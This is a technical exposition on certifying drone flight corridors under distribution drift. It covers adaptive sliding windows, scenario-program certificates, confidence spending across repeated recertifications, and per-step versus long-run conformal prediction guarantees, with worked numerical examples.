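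- Suppose they differ by more than 4S(r, δ). The true averages then differ by more than 2S(r, δ), so at least one of them is more than S(r, δ) away from the latest distribution. Some sample among the last 2r must therefore come from a distribution at least that far away, and every longer window contains that sample too.

Let D(r) be the largest discrepancy between the latest distribution and any of the last r. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the chosen window is at most a constant times

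min over r of [S(r, δ) + D(r)].

The error is therefore within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, although the algorithm has no prior information about the drift. This answered a question that Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can improve on the result by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it is given an upper bound on D(r) for every r.

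Under steady drift, the algorithm achieves essentially the same cube-root rate as a method that knows Δ. It can do far better when Δ is a misleading guide to the total drift. Suppose the distribution alternates between two states that differ by Δ = 10^-4. The window rule for a known Δ allows for drift that accumulates, so it uses only 368 flights and gives an error of 11%. But D(r) never exceeds 10^-4 here, so the adaptive algorithm can use all 50,000 recorded flights, which gives an error of about 0.6% with the same unit constants.

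### One change point

Suppose the drone moved to a new site 600 flights ago, and a crosswind there pushes it to the right of its path on 80% of flights, up from 20% at the old site. The operators have 4,096 recorded flights and track only this event. For simplicity, let S(r, δ) = 1/√r, which is at least two standard deviations of the share, and let every share equal its expected value.

| Window r | Share in last r | Share in last 2r | Difference | 4S(r, δ) | Decision |
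|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 35 points | Double |
| 256 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 25 points | Double |
| 512 | 80% | 55% | 25 points | 18 points | Stop |

The algorithm returns 512 flights, all from the new site. (For windows of up to 64 flights it always doubles, because the two shares can never differ by more than 50 points.)

It does much worse soon after the move. After only 100 flights at the new site, every comparison stays below its threshold and the window grows to the whole record. The operators would then estimate the share at 21% when it is 80%. The first early stop comes 214 flights after the move, whereas a sequential bet tuned to this jump would raise an alarm after about 8. The theorem allows this failure because its bound contains the term 21S(r, δ), which is above 1 for windows shorter than 441 flights.

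The actual constants make the algorithm even slower. For a single event and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an S(r, δ) of about 4.2/√r, so the algorithm can't stop at any window shorter than 2,048 flights, even if the share jumps from 0 to 100%. Like the cube-root rule, the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't provide usable settings.

Step 2 can also require a lot of computation. Sorting the errors is enough for corridors, but for classifiers one has to flip the labels of the newer half of the data and find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, for every window. For distributions that stay constant between jumps, *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by searching a finite set of trained models instead of the whole family.

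### Why no method can certify the next step from data alone

The algorithm returns a window length but no number to put in a certificate, because its error bound includes the drift error, which nobody observes. In the second example it returned the whole record, and nothing in its output showed that the estimate was off by 59 points. The theorem also concerns the distribution of the latest recorded flight, but the operators want to know about the next one.

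No other method can tell from the recorded gusts whether the next one will come from the same distribution. Suppose all recorded gusts came from one distribution, and the next gust comes either from that distribution or from a storm that no corridor withstands. The log has the same distribution in both cases. A method whose risk bound holds with confidence 1 − β in the storm case must therefore report a risk level of 100% with probability at least 1 − β in both cases.

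The argument also applies when the operators assume only that the last change is at most 3% in total variation. The next distribution could then be 97% the old one and 3% such storms, which could raise a risk of 5% to 7.85%. The total variation inequality gives a bound of 8%, and no number of recorded flights could justify a much lower one.

Even the latest recorded flight provides little information about the distribution it came from. If half of the gusts were already such storms, this flight would still have a 50% chance of meeting an ordinary gust and producing a normal log. A method that certified a risk below 50% from normal logs would then be wrong about half the time, not once in a million. Mazzetto and Upfal accordingly say that estimating the drift is often impossible. Overcoming this requires additional information, either more samples from each distribution or knowledge of how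 the distribution changes.

### Several samples from each distribution

A fleet that flies 100 missions a day gets 100 samples from nearly the same distribution. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that n samples from each of two distributions are enough to estimate the discrepancy between them to within order 1/√n. They argue that in tasks such as spam filtering the distribution doesn't change within a day and often stays the same over longer known cycles, so one estimate per cycle is enough.

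If the drone fleet makes 100 flights on each of two days, the largest difference between the days in the share of flights inside any corridor averages about 17 percentage points, even without drift. With 10,000 flights a day, it averages 1.8 points. This noise would hide a drift of 1 point per day, although operators could see the drift over a month. Mohri and Muñoz Medina did not test the estimation step, because they gave the algorithm the true discrepancies in their simulations. Under those conditions, a weighted average of past models beat both an equal average and an average of the last 100 models.

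Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, divide the record into segments, such as months, with a fixed distribution in each. The learner has many labelled examples from past segments and a moderate number from the current one, perhaps from its first few days. It uses these examples to estimate the discrepancy between the current segment and each past one. The error bound for the current segment contains

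Σ q_t disc(current segment, segment t),

where q_t is the total weight on segment t. The bound also contains a statistical term that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. Their algorithm chooses the weights and the model together, so an old segment that resembles the current one can count for more than a recent one that doesn't. It outperformed the earlier method of Mohri and Muñoz Medina on every task they tried.

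This measures the drift between past and present, but the estimate needs data from the segment where the model will be used. The learner measures the first days of the month and assumes that the rest of the month has the same distribution. If the wind changes on the tenth, the estimate from the first nine days does not account for the change. When the new segment has few or no labels, the learner can use the discrepancy between inputs instead of the labelled discrepancy, but only if some model in the family gives nearly correct labels.

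### Physical limits and cycles

Engineers can sometimes derive a bound on drift from its cause. Vertovec and colleagues derived theirs from the expected wear of brakes, and Dixit and colleagues used the maximum acceleration of an obstacle. For the drone, bench tests of worn propellers could show how many millimetres the tracking error moves per flight, which gives a bound in Wasserstein distance. The operators would still have to assume that the next change is ordinary wear and not a cracked blade.

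Weather has no comparable limit on its drift rate. Physics limits how strong a gust can be, but a passing front can replace the whole distribution of gusts within hours. The limit on gust strength therefore supports a worst-case design but doesn't justify assuming a small Δ.

Cycles are easier to handle because their timing is known. *Black-Mamba* (2026), a study of forecasting under drift, defines drift as the change that remains after conditioning on the available information. Daily and weekly cycles often stop counting as drift once a model includes the right inputs. The drone's operators could compare June mornings only with earlier June mornings, so the ordinary change of seasons would no longer count towards Δ.

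Splitting 50,000 flights by hour and month leaves only about 174 per group. It also replaces one assumption with another, that the next June will resemble earlier ones. A five-year record contains only five Junes, however many flights took place in each.

### Carrying old samples forward

If operators know how a system moves, they can correct old samples instead of discarding them. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019), in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, consider independent copies of a system that start from random states and then follow known equations of motion. They use the equations to calculate where a copy measured at an earlier time will be at the final time T. If the equations are exact, the calculated states have the same distribution as states measured at T, so an old sample is as useful as a new one, however far the distribution has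 moved.

Any errors in the equations or their numerical solution accumulate, so older samples become less accurate. Boskos and colleagues calculate how far back the samples remain useful, which again leads to a window. Its length depends on errors in the model, not on the total drift.

In the drone example, suppose wear moves the errors by 0.05 mm per flight in a known direction. Operators can correct each old error by adding 0.05 mm for every flight since it was recorded, which comes to 5 cm after 1,000 flights. If they know the rate only to within 10%, the remaining drift is at most 0.005 mm per flight. With the 50 cm safety margin used earlier, the ratio of movement per flight to margin falls from 10^-4 to 10^-5, and the certified risk level falls from 7.2% to about 2.4%.

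In *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2024) extend the method to linear systems with random disturbances and noisy, incomplete measurements. The method needs independent copies of the system, such as identical factory machines repeating the same task. They estimate each copy's state from its measurements and enlarge the Wasserstein ball to allow for the estimation error. The distributions may be unknown, but the method requires knowing the matrices that govern the motion, limits on the starting states and disturbances, and some constants describing the sensor noise. They suggest taking those constants from hardware specifications.

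Operators who know the equations can predict the next distribution, which they cannot do from past data alone. The prediction is valid only while the equations still hold. If a heavier payload changes the drone's motion, for example, old samples carried forward with the old equations would be wrong in a consistent direction.

### Later adaptive algorithms

The original algorithm needs to know the rate at which the statistical error shrinks. To estimate a distribution over k categories, it uses √(k/r), so k must be finite and known. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, removes this requirement by estimating the statistical error from the data as

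(1/√r) Σ √(share of category i),

plus a term for the confidence level. The categories may change over time, like the products of an online shop, and there may be infinitely many.

The new bound can be much smaller than the old one. Suppose a drone's software can report 1,000 fault codes, and among the last 1,000 flights, 900 had no fault and ten codes occurred ten times each. The old bound is √(1,000/1,000) = 1, which is useless, while the new one is about 0.06 before the confidence term. The algorithm again tries windows of doubling length, but it skips any window whose estimated statistical error is no smaller than that of an earlier one. It compares each window it doesn't skip with all those it has kept, and stops when the new window differs from one of them by more than their statistical errors can explain. The error bound still contains the unknown drift.

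*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to several imperfect labelling rules whose accuracy changes over time. Without correct labels, the algorithm estimates the rules' accuracy from how often they agree with each other, and it uses changes in these agreement rates to choose its window. In tests on synthetic data, images and videos, its accuracy stayed high as the drift changed, while fixed-length windows were not consistently accurate. The 2025 version lists further adaptive results for model selection and for compressing data into a few representative points.

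### Testing a drift bound on old records

Operators who assume a drift bound can at least check whether it would have held in the past. They could compare each month's gusts with the next month's and count how often the measured discrepancy, after allowing for statistical error, exceeded the bound. This requires a long record with enough flights in each period to distinguish drift from noise.

The estimated drift rate depends on the time span over which it is measured. A distribution that alternates between two states has a high daily drift rate but hardly moves over a year. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), which argues that detecting drift is an ill-posed problem, notes that most detectors leave the window length to the user. It is therefore better to measure drift over days, weeks and months separately, and the resulting drift profile can replace the single Δ in the subset argument.

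Suppose the record covers 60 monthly changes and none exceeded the bound. If monthly changes are independent and come from one distribution, the operators can be 95% confident that the next change has at most a 4.9% chance of exceeding the bound. At the confidence level used for the drone, β = 10^-6, the limit rises to 21%. Reducing it to 1% at 95% confidence would take 299 months without an exceedance, or about 25 years. A certificate that reports only β omits this uncertainty about the drift bound, which is far greater than the one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample.

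This calculation is also a scenario argument, with monthly changes in place of gusts. It allows the gusts to drift but assumes that the size of the monthly changes follows a fixed distribution. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed distribution of gusts, and operators can test it by checking whether the changes were larger later in the record. The assumption fails if next month's change has a cause that is absent from the record, such as a new payload or a new site.

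## How much confidence is left after many recertifications

A long deployment needs many certificates, and each has its own chance β of being false. Suppose for now that the gusts don't drift and the drone's operators issue 10,000 certificates at a risk level of 5%, each from 181 new flights. The binomial bound then gives β = 10^-3 for every certificate, so on average about ten of the 10,000 will be false.

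### What the certificates promise together

The operators might want all K certificates to be true, a small expected number of false ones, or a guarantee that at least a given share is true. Let F_k be 1 if certificate k is false and 0 otherwise, and let β_k be its confidence parameter.

If any certificate is false, the sum F_1 + … + F_K is at least 1. The probability of this is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is the union bound:

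P(at least one is false) ≤ β_1 + … + β_K.

The expected number of false certificates is the expected value of the same sum. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

E[number of false certificates] ≤ β_1 + … + β_K.

Neither argument requires independent windows, so two certificates may share most or all of their flights. For 10,000 certificates at 10^-3 each, the sum is 10. This is useless as a bound on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but it limits the expected number of false certificates to 10.

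The expected share of false certificates is at most the average β_k, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that a share s or more are false is at most this average divided by s. In the example, the probability that at least 1% of the certificates are false is at most 10%. If no two windows overlap, a Chernoff bound lowers this limit to below 10^-60.

All these bounds assume that β_k is valid for the certificate the operators issue. It is not valid if they compute a corridor after every flight and adopt the narrowest. The same problem arises when picking the best of several hardening radii. A guarantee that all the certificates are true covers whichever one the operators choose. Without one, operators who decide to renew, for example after a monitor's alarm, should use only flights made after the decision.

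In *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019), a statistician makes a similar choice, deciding at each step whether to report a confidence interval. The method limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss their target. According to the survey *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), the data at each step are independent, unlike the data in successive sliding windows.

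### Dividing the confidence among certificates

To keep the chance of any false certificate below 10^-3, the operators can give each of the 10,000 certificates an equal share, β_k = 10^-7. Each certificate then needs 374 flights instead of 181. Zieglmeier and colleagues note that the number of scenarios grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so sharing β among K certificates adds roughly ln(K)/ε flights to each. This approximation gives 184 extra flights here, and the exact increase is 193.

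The operators could also keep the 181 flights and accept a weaker guarantee. With β = 10^-7 per certificate, the same flights support a risk level of about 10%. The 10,000 certificates, which individually guarantee a risk level of 5%, therefore jointly guarantee about 10%, with a total β of 10^-3.

Equal shares require a maximum number of certificates, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out for clinical trials that keep adding treatments. For a deployment of unknown length, operators need shares that add up to at most β over an infinite sequence. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one such rule is

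β_k = 6β/(π²k²).

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) describes a family of rules in which β_k is proportional to k^(−α) for any α above 1. Earlier methods used α = 2 and α = 1.1. The table shows how many flights the drone needs under each rule, with a total β of 10^-3 and ε = 5%.

| Certificate | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | Equal shares of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 192 | 231 | 374 |
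| 10th | 289 | 285 | 374 |
| 100th | 384 | 337 | 374 |
| 1,000th | 478 | 389 | 374 |
| 10,000th | 571 | 441 | 374 |

Over all 10,000 certificates, α = 2 requires an average of about 530 flights per certificate, and α = 1.1 requires about 420. With the smaller exponent, not knowing the length of the deployment raises the number of flights required by only about 12%, and the guarantee continues after the 10,000th certificate.

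If the number of certificates has a known limit, the sum is finite and α can be below 1. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, used this to test a series of candidate designs and found that α = 0.1 was close to optimal, requiring 5% to 15% fewer test samples than a rule for infinite sequences. For the drone, α = 0.1 gives the certificates nearly equal shares, so the first needs 357 flights and the last needs 376.

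Statisticians call such rules alpha-spending, and *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that they are generally conservative. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes a further problem called alpha-death, in which the shares shrink towards zero until nearly every later test fails to reject its hypothesis. A scenario certificate can avoid this as long as operators can collect more samples.

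In an example from *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, an engineer tests candidate designs one after another on fresh samples and accepts the first that passes without a violation. The permitted risk is 10%, and the best design has a risk of 7.4%. As the shares shrink, each test needs more samples, so even the best design becomes less likely to pass. With α = 1.1, the probability that a million attempts all fail is above 98%. Allowing more violations in later tests solves the problem.

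### A spending rule in use

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, tune a controller by trying out settings, none of which may be unsafe. This requires a bound on the measurement noise in every trial. In trial t, a scenario program finds the smallest bound that covers a set of simulated noise values, with a risk level of 10% and a confidence parameter of 6β/(π²t²). The union bound then makes all these certificates valid together. (The proof has "for all t" in one place where it needs "for some t", but the inequality is the right one.)

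The paper's test with a simulated robot arm covered 200 settings with β = 10^-3, and no safety violation was observed. For two noisy measurements per trial, the rule requires 94 noise samples in the first trial and 201 in the last. Equal shares would require 143 in each trial. The difference hardly matters here because a computer generates the samples from a known distribution.

Tokmak and colleagues divide the confidence among the trials, but not the risk level. Even if every certificate is true, the noise may exceed its bound with a probability of up to 10% in each trial, or up to 20 times on average in 200 trials. Their main theorem states that all trials are safe with probability 90%, which does not follow from separate bounds for each trial. This gap probably made no difference for the robot arm, because the proof compares the root of the summed squares of the noise with that of the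 bounds, and for normally distributed noise the latter is almost always much larger.

### Why drift raises the price

Under drift, extra flights have to be older ones, which provide less evidence about the next flight. At a drift rate of Δ = 10^-4 with β = 10^-3, the smallest risk level that the subset argument for sliding windows can certify is 6.1%, using about 580 flights. With β = 10^-7, the best window grows to about 720 flights and the smallest certifiable risk level rises to 7.5%.

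At a drift rate of 5 × 10^-5, the operators can certify 5% once with β = 10^-3, but they cannot do so with β = 10^-7, however many flights they have on record. They therefore can't divide a total β of 10^-3 among 10,000 certificates.

The risk level ε rises only moderately because it grows roughly with the square root of ln(1/β). At Δ = 10^-4 and α = 2, it is 8.7% for the 10,000th certificate and passes 10% only after more than five million certificates. But it never stops rising, so no spending rule can hold a fixed risk level forever under constant drift. Operators can instead limit the total β per year, for example to 10^-3, and accept that the chance of a false certificate adds up over the years.

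All the certificates rely on the same assumed drift rate, so if that rate is too low, many of them can be false at once.

### False certificates come in runs

If the operators issue a certificate after every flight, each from the latest 181, consecutive certificates share 180 flights. False certificates therefore tend to come in runs, each lasting until a gust pushes the drone far enough out to widen the corridor. Without drift, the next flight has about a 4.5% chance of ending a run, so a run lasts about 22 certificates on average.

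The table compares 10,000 such certificates with 10,000 from separate windows. The 35% figure is an approximation that treats the runs as independent.

| | Separate windows | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1,810,000 | 10,180 |
| Expected number of false certificates | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Chance of at least one false certificate | 99.99% | about 35% |

With separate windows, nearly every operator gets some false certificates, scattered over the deployment. With a sliding window, about two operators in three get none, and the others get them in long runs. Anyone who relies on the corridor during such a run is worse off than the average suggests. But when a certificate is false, the violation probability usually exceeds the limit only slightly, averaging 5.6% in this example.

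Runs make it much harder to guarantee the share of true certificates. The usual tool is a method by Janson, which *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) explains: split the dependent terms into groups whose members are independent. For the drone, one can put every 181st certificate into the same group, because their windows don't overlap. This gives 181 groups. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) states Janson's inequality, which for certificates becomes

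P(share of false certificates ≥ q + s) ≤ exp(−2s²K/χ),

where q is the expected share and χ is the fractional chromatic number of the overlaps, here equal to the number of groups. Overlap thus reduces 10,000 certificates to the equivalent of about 55 independent ones. For q = 0.1% and a total share of 1%, the bound is 0.99, which is useless.

The inequality is especially weak for rare events. The same grouping also works with a Chernoff bound, which replaces 2s² with KL(0.01, 0.001) = 0.0141 and gives 0.46. Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.10 without using the structure of the windows. The Chernoff bound becomes tighter than Markov's after about 30,000 certificates and falls below 10^-33 for a million.

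### Repeating until one design passes

Engineers sometimes solve many scenario programs to obtain a single design. In Calafiore's *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, the engineer solves a small program and tests the resulting design on fresh samples. If the design violates the constraints on too large a share of those samples, the engineer discards it and starts again with new scenarios.

Here the confidence does not run out, however many attempts it takes. Let p be the probability that an attempt passes the test, and b the probability that it passes although its risk is above ε. The procedure ends with a bad design at attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail the test and attempt k passes wrongly. Adding up over k gives

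b + (1 − p)b + (1 − p)²b + … = b/p.

This number is fixed, and a larger test can make it as small as desired. All attempts are independent and follow the same distribution, and the engineer uses only one result, so no spending rule is needed.

The scenario program can therefore be much smaller. If an attempt succeeds with probability 60% and the test is perfect, the procedure takes 1.67 attempts on average and finishes within 23 attempts with probability above 1 − 10^-9. In one example, Calafiore designs ten control inputs for an uncertain linear system, with ε = 0.5% and β = 10^-12. A single program would need 10,440 scenarios, while the repetitive method uses 2,000 scenarios and 63,000 test samples per attempt. Over 100 runs, the repetitive method averaged 1.27 attempts and never took more than four. A run took 224 seconds on average, compared with 2,790 seconds for the single program.

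This uses less computing time but more data. It is useful when the samples come from a simulator and testing a design is much faster than optimising one. For the drone, every test sample would be another flight. The accepted design's guarantee also becomes outdated as the environment drifts, like that of any other design. Each new round produces one more certificate, and the failure probabilities of successive rounds add up as before.

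### Learning the sample size from earlier solutions

Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, consider a planner that has to keep solving similar programs. They want the smallest number of scenarios with which a chosen share of the solutions, 90% in their experiments, has a risk of at most ε. (They use the letter β for this 90%, so it means the probability of success.) At each step, the planner

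1. solves the program with N scenarios and evaluates the risk V of the solution;
2. fits a number θ to all pairs of V and N so far;
3. picks the smallest N for which the fitted distribution puts at least 90% of its probability on risks up to ε.

The fitted distribution is a Beta, with density proportional to v^(θ−1)(1 − v)^(N−θ) and mean θ/(N + 1). If a program always has exactly d support constraints, this is the true distribution of its risk, with θ = d. For the drone, θ is therefore known to be 2, and 77 flights are enough for 90% of the corridors to have a risk of at most 5%. The method is more useful when engineers don't know how many scenarios determine the solution, or know only a loose upper bound.

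Berger and Jungers prove that the method works for programs of fixed complexity, in which a unique set of d scenarios always determines the solution. With probability one, θ converges to d, and N eventually stays within 1 of its best possible value. They show that the average log-likelihood approaches a function with a single peak at d, whatever sample sizes the planner has used.

Another test applied the method to a non-convex problem, which the theorem does not cover. The planner chooses a path of 100 points that passes between two obstacles at uncertain heights. In the version with drift, the obstacles also move from side to side, with a period of about 63 steps. The fit weights each solution in proportion to its step number, so newer solutions count more. Over 100 steps, with ε = 10%, the risk stayed within the limit about 90% of the time, as intended. With so few steps, chance alone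 could shift this figure by about 3 percentage points.

In this experiment, the planner drew its scenarios from the current distribution and computed each path's risk from it. Only the fitted θ relied on older data, so the result shows that the sample size can adjust to a change the planner already knows about. The experiment does not test a planner that has to use old scenarios.

The method's main practical limitation is that it requires evaluating the risk at each step. When Berger and Jungers could not compute the risk directly, they drew 10,000 samples per solution, which gives the risk to within 2.5 percentage points with probability 1 − 10^-5. The drone's operators can't fly 10,000 test flights to save about a hundred flights on the next certificate. At a drift rate of 10^-4, the total drift over those 10,000 flights could reach 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

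The theory assumes that nothing changes between steps, and Berger and Jungers leave slow variation to future work. Even without drift, the method can miss its target. On one problem with 400 variables, the number of scenarios that determined the solution varied widely, and fewer than 90% of the solutions met the limit.

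## Which promise protects better: each certificate or the long-run average?

Suppose the drone makes 10,000 flights through a corridor that the operators can't widen because buildings stand on both sides. Flights 5,001 to 5,500 take place in a storm, and all of them leave the corridor. No other flight does. The long-run violation frequency is 500/10,000, or 5%, so operators who promised 5% over the whole deployment have kept their promise, even though anyone who relied on the corridor during the storm had no protection.

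The frequency so far rises to 9.1% by flight 5,500, and the remaining 4,500 calm flights bring it back to 5%. If the storm had come last, the frequency so far would never have exceeded 5%.

### What certificates cover in the storm

Suppose the operators instead certify the corridor for the next flight, with ε = 5% and β = 10^-6. They assume a drift rate of Δ = 10^-5 and use a sliding window. The subset argument requires this window to contain about 530 flights. The assumed drift rate is correct in calm weather, but when the storm begins, the distribution of errors moves by the maximum total variation distance of 1, because calm errors always lie inside the corridor and storm errors always outside it.

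A correct drift bound has to allow this jump. If the operators set Δ = 1 for every step, they can never issue a certificate, even in calm weather. If they know from a forecast when the storm will begin and end, they can set Δ_t = 1 at those two steps and 10^-5 everywhere else.

| | Flights 1–5,000 | Flight 5,001 | Flights 5,002–5,500 | Flights 5,501–6,030 | Flights 6,031–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
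| True risk | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct bound, Δ = 1 throughout | None | None | None | None | None |
| Correct bound, storm dates known | 5% | None | None | None | 5% |
| Incorrect bound, renewal after every flight | 5% | 5% (false) | None | None | 5% |
| Incorrect bound, no renewal | 5% | 5% (false) | 5% (false) | 5% | 5% |

With the incorrect bound, the damage depends on how often the operators renew the certificate. A scenario program has to fit every flight in its window, so after the first violation it returns a corridor wider than the gap between the buildings. Operators who never renew suffer 500 violations. Those who renew after every flight and stop when they have no certificate suffer one, but to resume after the storm they need 530 calm flights, which they could make over open ground.

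In practice, calm flights would occasionally leave the corridor too, so a single violation would be weaker evidence. The CUSUM monitor with λ = 1.05 and a threshold of 1,000 would raise its alarm after ten storm flights.

### Why no certificate withstands every shift

No method can rule out that first violation from data alone, because you can't tell from a log of calm flights that a storm comes next. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that for any method that returns only finite prediction ranges, some shift puts the outcome outside almost every range the method may return.

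The proof also applies to the corridor if the operators are free to choose its width. In calm weather, the corridor lies within some distance K of the path with probability at least 99%. If the next error is certain to exceed K, the drone leaves the corridor with probability at least 99%. The same argument works for any probability below 100%, so a method with finite corridors can't certify any risk level below 100% against every possible shift.

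For other designs, the proof requires a disturbance that defeats nearly every design the method might choose. Suppose one controller fails only in winds from the left and another only in winds from the right. If a distribution fixed in advance gives each wind a probability of one half, either controller fails half the time. If the distribution can depend on the choice, all the probability can fall on the wind that defeats the chosen controller. Only a design that withstands every physically possible disturbance avoids this, and such a design is as conservative as one from robust optimisation.

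A guarantee can fail even under a milder shift, in which the mix of winds changes but each wind still affects the drone as before. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that no method can then use a finite sample to guarantee the coverage of a finite range, unless we know either how the mix changed or how the outcome depends on the wind.

### Averages that useless corridors can meet

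*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also calls one-step guarantees impossible on arbitrary data, and aims for coverage on average while keeping the ranges short. The ranges must be kept short because an average alone is easy to meet. Operators could meet it by cancelling 19 flights out of 20 and flying the twentieth in a corridor of zero width. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar scheme as a baseline. The scheme cycles through infinite and empty ranges without using the data, and its coverage frequency is exactly on target at the end of every cycle.

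Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore propose a stricter measure, which adds up the distance between V_t and its target over all steps. A corridor with a risk of exactly 5% on every flight scores 0. Over 10,000 flights, the alternating scheme scores 9,500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.95 = 950. The storm example scores 950 too, since it also has 9,500 flights with no risk and 500 with certain failure. (The measure penalises excessive caution as well, so a corridor that no flight ever leaves scores 500.)

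For independent data, Liang and colleagues give a method that recalibrates whenever it detects drift. Under gradual drift, its average distance from the target is at most on the order of the cube root of the drift per step, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes over time. This again matches the rate from learning theory, and the method doesn't need the amount of drift as an input. But the bound is an average over steps, so any single step can still be far from the target.

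### Guarantees over shorter stretches

Defenders of averages can reply that a sensible feedback rule would prevent the storm example. Adaptive conformal inference lowers its level after every violation and eventually grounds the drone. Fang shows that the rule makes at most αk + (1 + γ(1 + α))/γ errors in any stretch of k steps. For 500 flights with α = 5% and γ = 0.005, the limit is 226 errors.

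Most of these violations are possible only because the level may have risen close to 100% during the calm. If the operators cap it at 5%, every stretch starts at 5% or below, so by the telescoping argument the excess is at most 11 violations over any stretch, whenever it begins. At most 35 violations can then occur during the storm.

The table compares the worst cases that different guarantees allow, calculated directly from their bounds. All but the first require that the operators can ground the drone.

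| Guarantee | Most violations in the 500 storm flights |
|---|---|
| 5% over all 10,000 flights | 500 |
| Within 2/√T of 5% after every flight T | 314 |
| At most 5% of all flights so far, after every flight | 275 |
| Adaptive rule, γ = 0.005 | 226 |
| Adaptive rule with the level capped at 5% | 35 |
| At most 5% of the latest 500 flights, after every flight | 25 |

Fang gives methods for the two guarantees with "at most 5%". These methods also bound the average of the true risks V_t, with 95% confidence at all times simultaneously. An observed frequency can be low by luck, so they add a safety margin to the count of violations before adjusting the level. They also keep a reserve for a sudden failure. Any method with this kind of guarantee needs such a reserve, because the next flight might be the first in a storm. With a 5% target, any such method must ground the drone for the first 19 flights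 with probability at least 95%. Fang's method for the average so far keeps it grounded for at least 309 flights.

A guarantee for the latest 500 flights is much harder to provide. The method calculates the recent total of violations by subtracting one total since the start from another, and each has a margin that keeps growing. The allowance for 500 flights stays at 25 violations, which the margins soon exceed. Fang therefore recommends windows that grow faster than the square root of the elapsed time.

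*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) handles short stretches differently. Its method starts a new learner at every step, runs each for a limited time and combines those still active. The paper measures performance by the quantile loss, which for a 5% target is 0.95 for each centimetre the corridor is too narrow and 0.05 for each centimetre it is too wide. Over any k consecutive flights, the method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed range by at most order B√k, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the largest possible error.

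But a small loss does not guarantee few violations, as Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge. If every storm error is 50 cm and the corridor extends 49.9 cm, all 500 flights leave it, yet the total loss is only 47.5 cm. That is far below B√k, which is about 112 m when B = 5 m.

### Guarantees for named situations

Operators can also keep separate averages for different situations. If they run one feedback loop for flights under a storm warning and another for all other flights, the storm loop allows at most 35 violations in 500 storm flights, whatever happened in calm weather. Multivalid methods, which Gui and colleagues summarise, extend this to many groups and to different ranges of the chosen limit, provided the scores are smoothly distributed. Controlling each range separately also rules out the alternating scheme, because flights with a zero-width corridor would also need a violation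 rate of 5%.

If the true risk is at most 5% in each group, the overall risk stays at most 5% when storms become more common, because any mixture of the groups has the same limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* makes the corresponding point for conditional coverage, and notes that the ranges become very large unless each category has many observations. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method that lets engineers specify a family of changes in the inputs and guarantees coverage under every change in it. For very rich families the coverage is no longer exact, but the method can estimate the error.

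These guarantees depend on choosing the right groups in advance. For example, a storm that arrives without a warning is counted in the calm-weather group. Each group's loop also has its own allowance of 11 excess violations, so a hundred groups could have 1,100 in total.

### Accuracy in stable conditions

Defenders of averages also reply that the same method can be accurate at each step when conditions are stable. Gui and colleagues tested their method of occasional overrides in 500 simulations of 250,000 steps from a fixed distribution, with a coverage target of 90%. When they allowed the gap to shrink as slowly as T^(−0.3), the overrides changed almost no predictions.

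This accuracy costs protection in the storm, where the limit of 2/√T allows about nine times as many violations as the capped rule.

### Harm that later caution can't repair

A long-run average of 5% allows one violation for every 19 safe flights. This is reasonable when the losses are small and add up. If a building's reserve of stored energy is too small in 5% of hours, its operators buy the shortfall at a higher price, and the yearly cost depends on the total shortfall. Comfort limits are similar, but timing matters more. Over 10,000 hours, 500 scattered hours above the temperature limit may be acceptable, but about the same number in a row, three weeks during a heatwave, would not be. A limit on violations in every stretch of time suits such a building better than a limit on their long-run frequency.

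If leaving the corridor means a fatal collision, later safe flights can't make up for it. A feedback rule that learns only from violations can't prevent the first one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to the control of physical systems, where the same limitation holds because the theorem for the adaptive rule concerns the average error rate.

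Certificates at least give a limit before the flight, and the operators can add these limits. But a 5% limit is far too high for collisions, because at that risk the drone would have only a 1% chance of surviving 90 flights. To keep the probability of any collision in 10,000 flights below 1%, the operators need a risk level of about 10^-6 per flight. With β = 10^-6, this requires 16.7 million sampled flights from a fixed distribution. Under drift, the sliding-window formula allows a drift rate of only about 10^-14 per flight.

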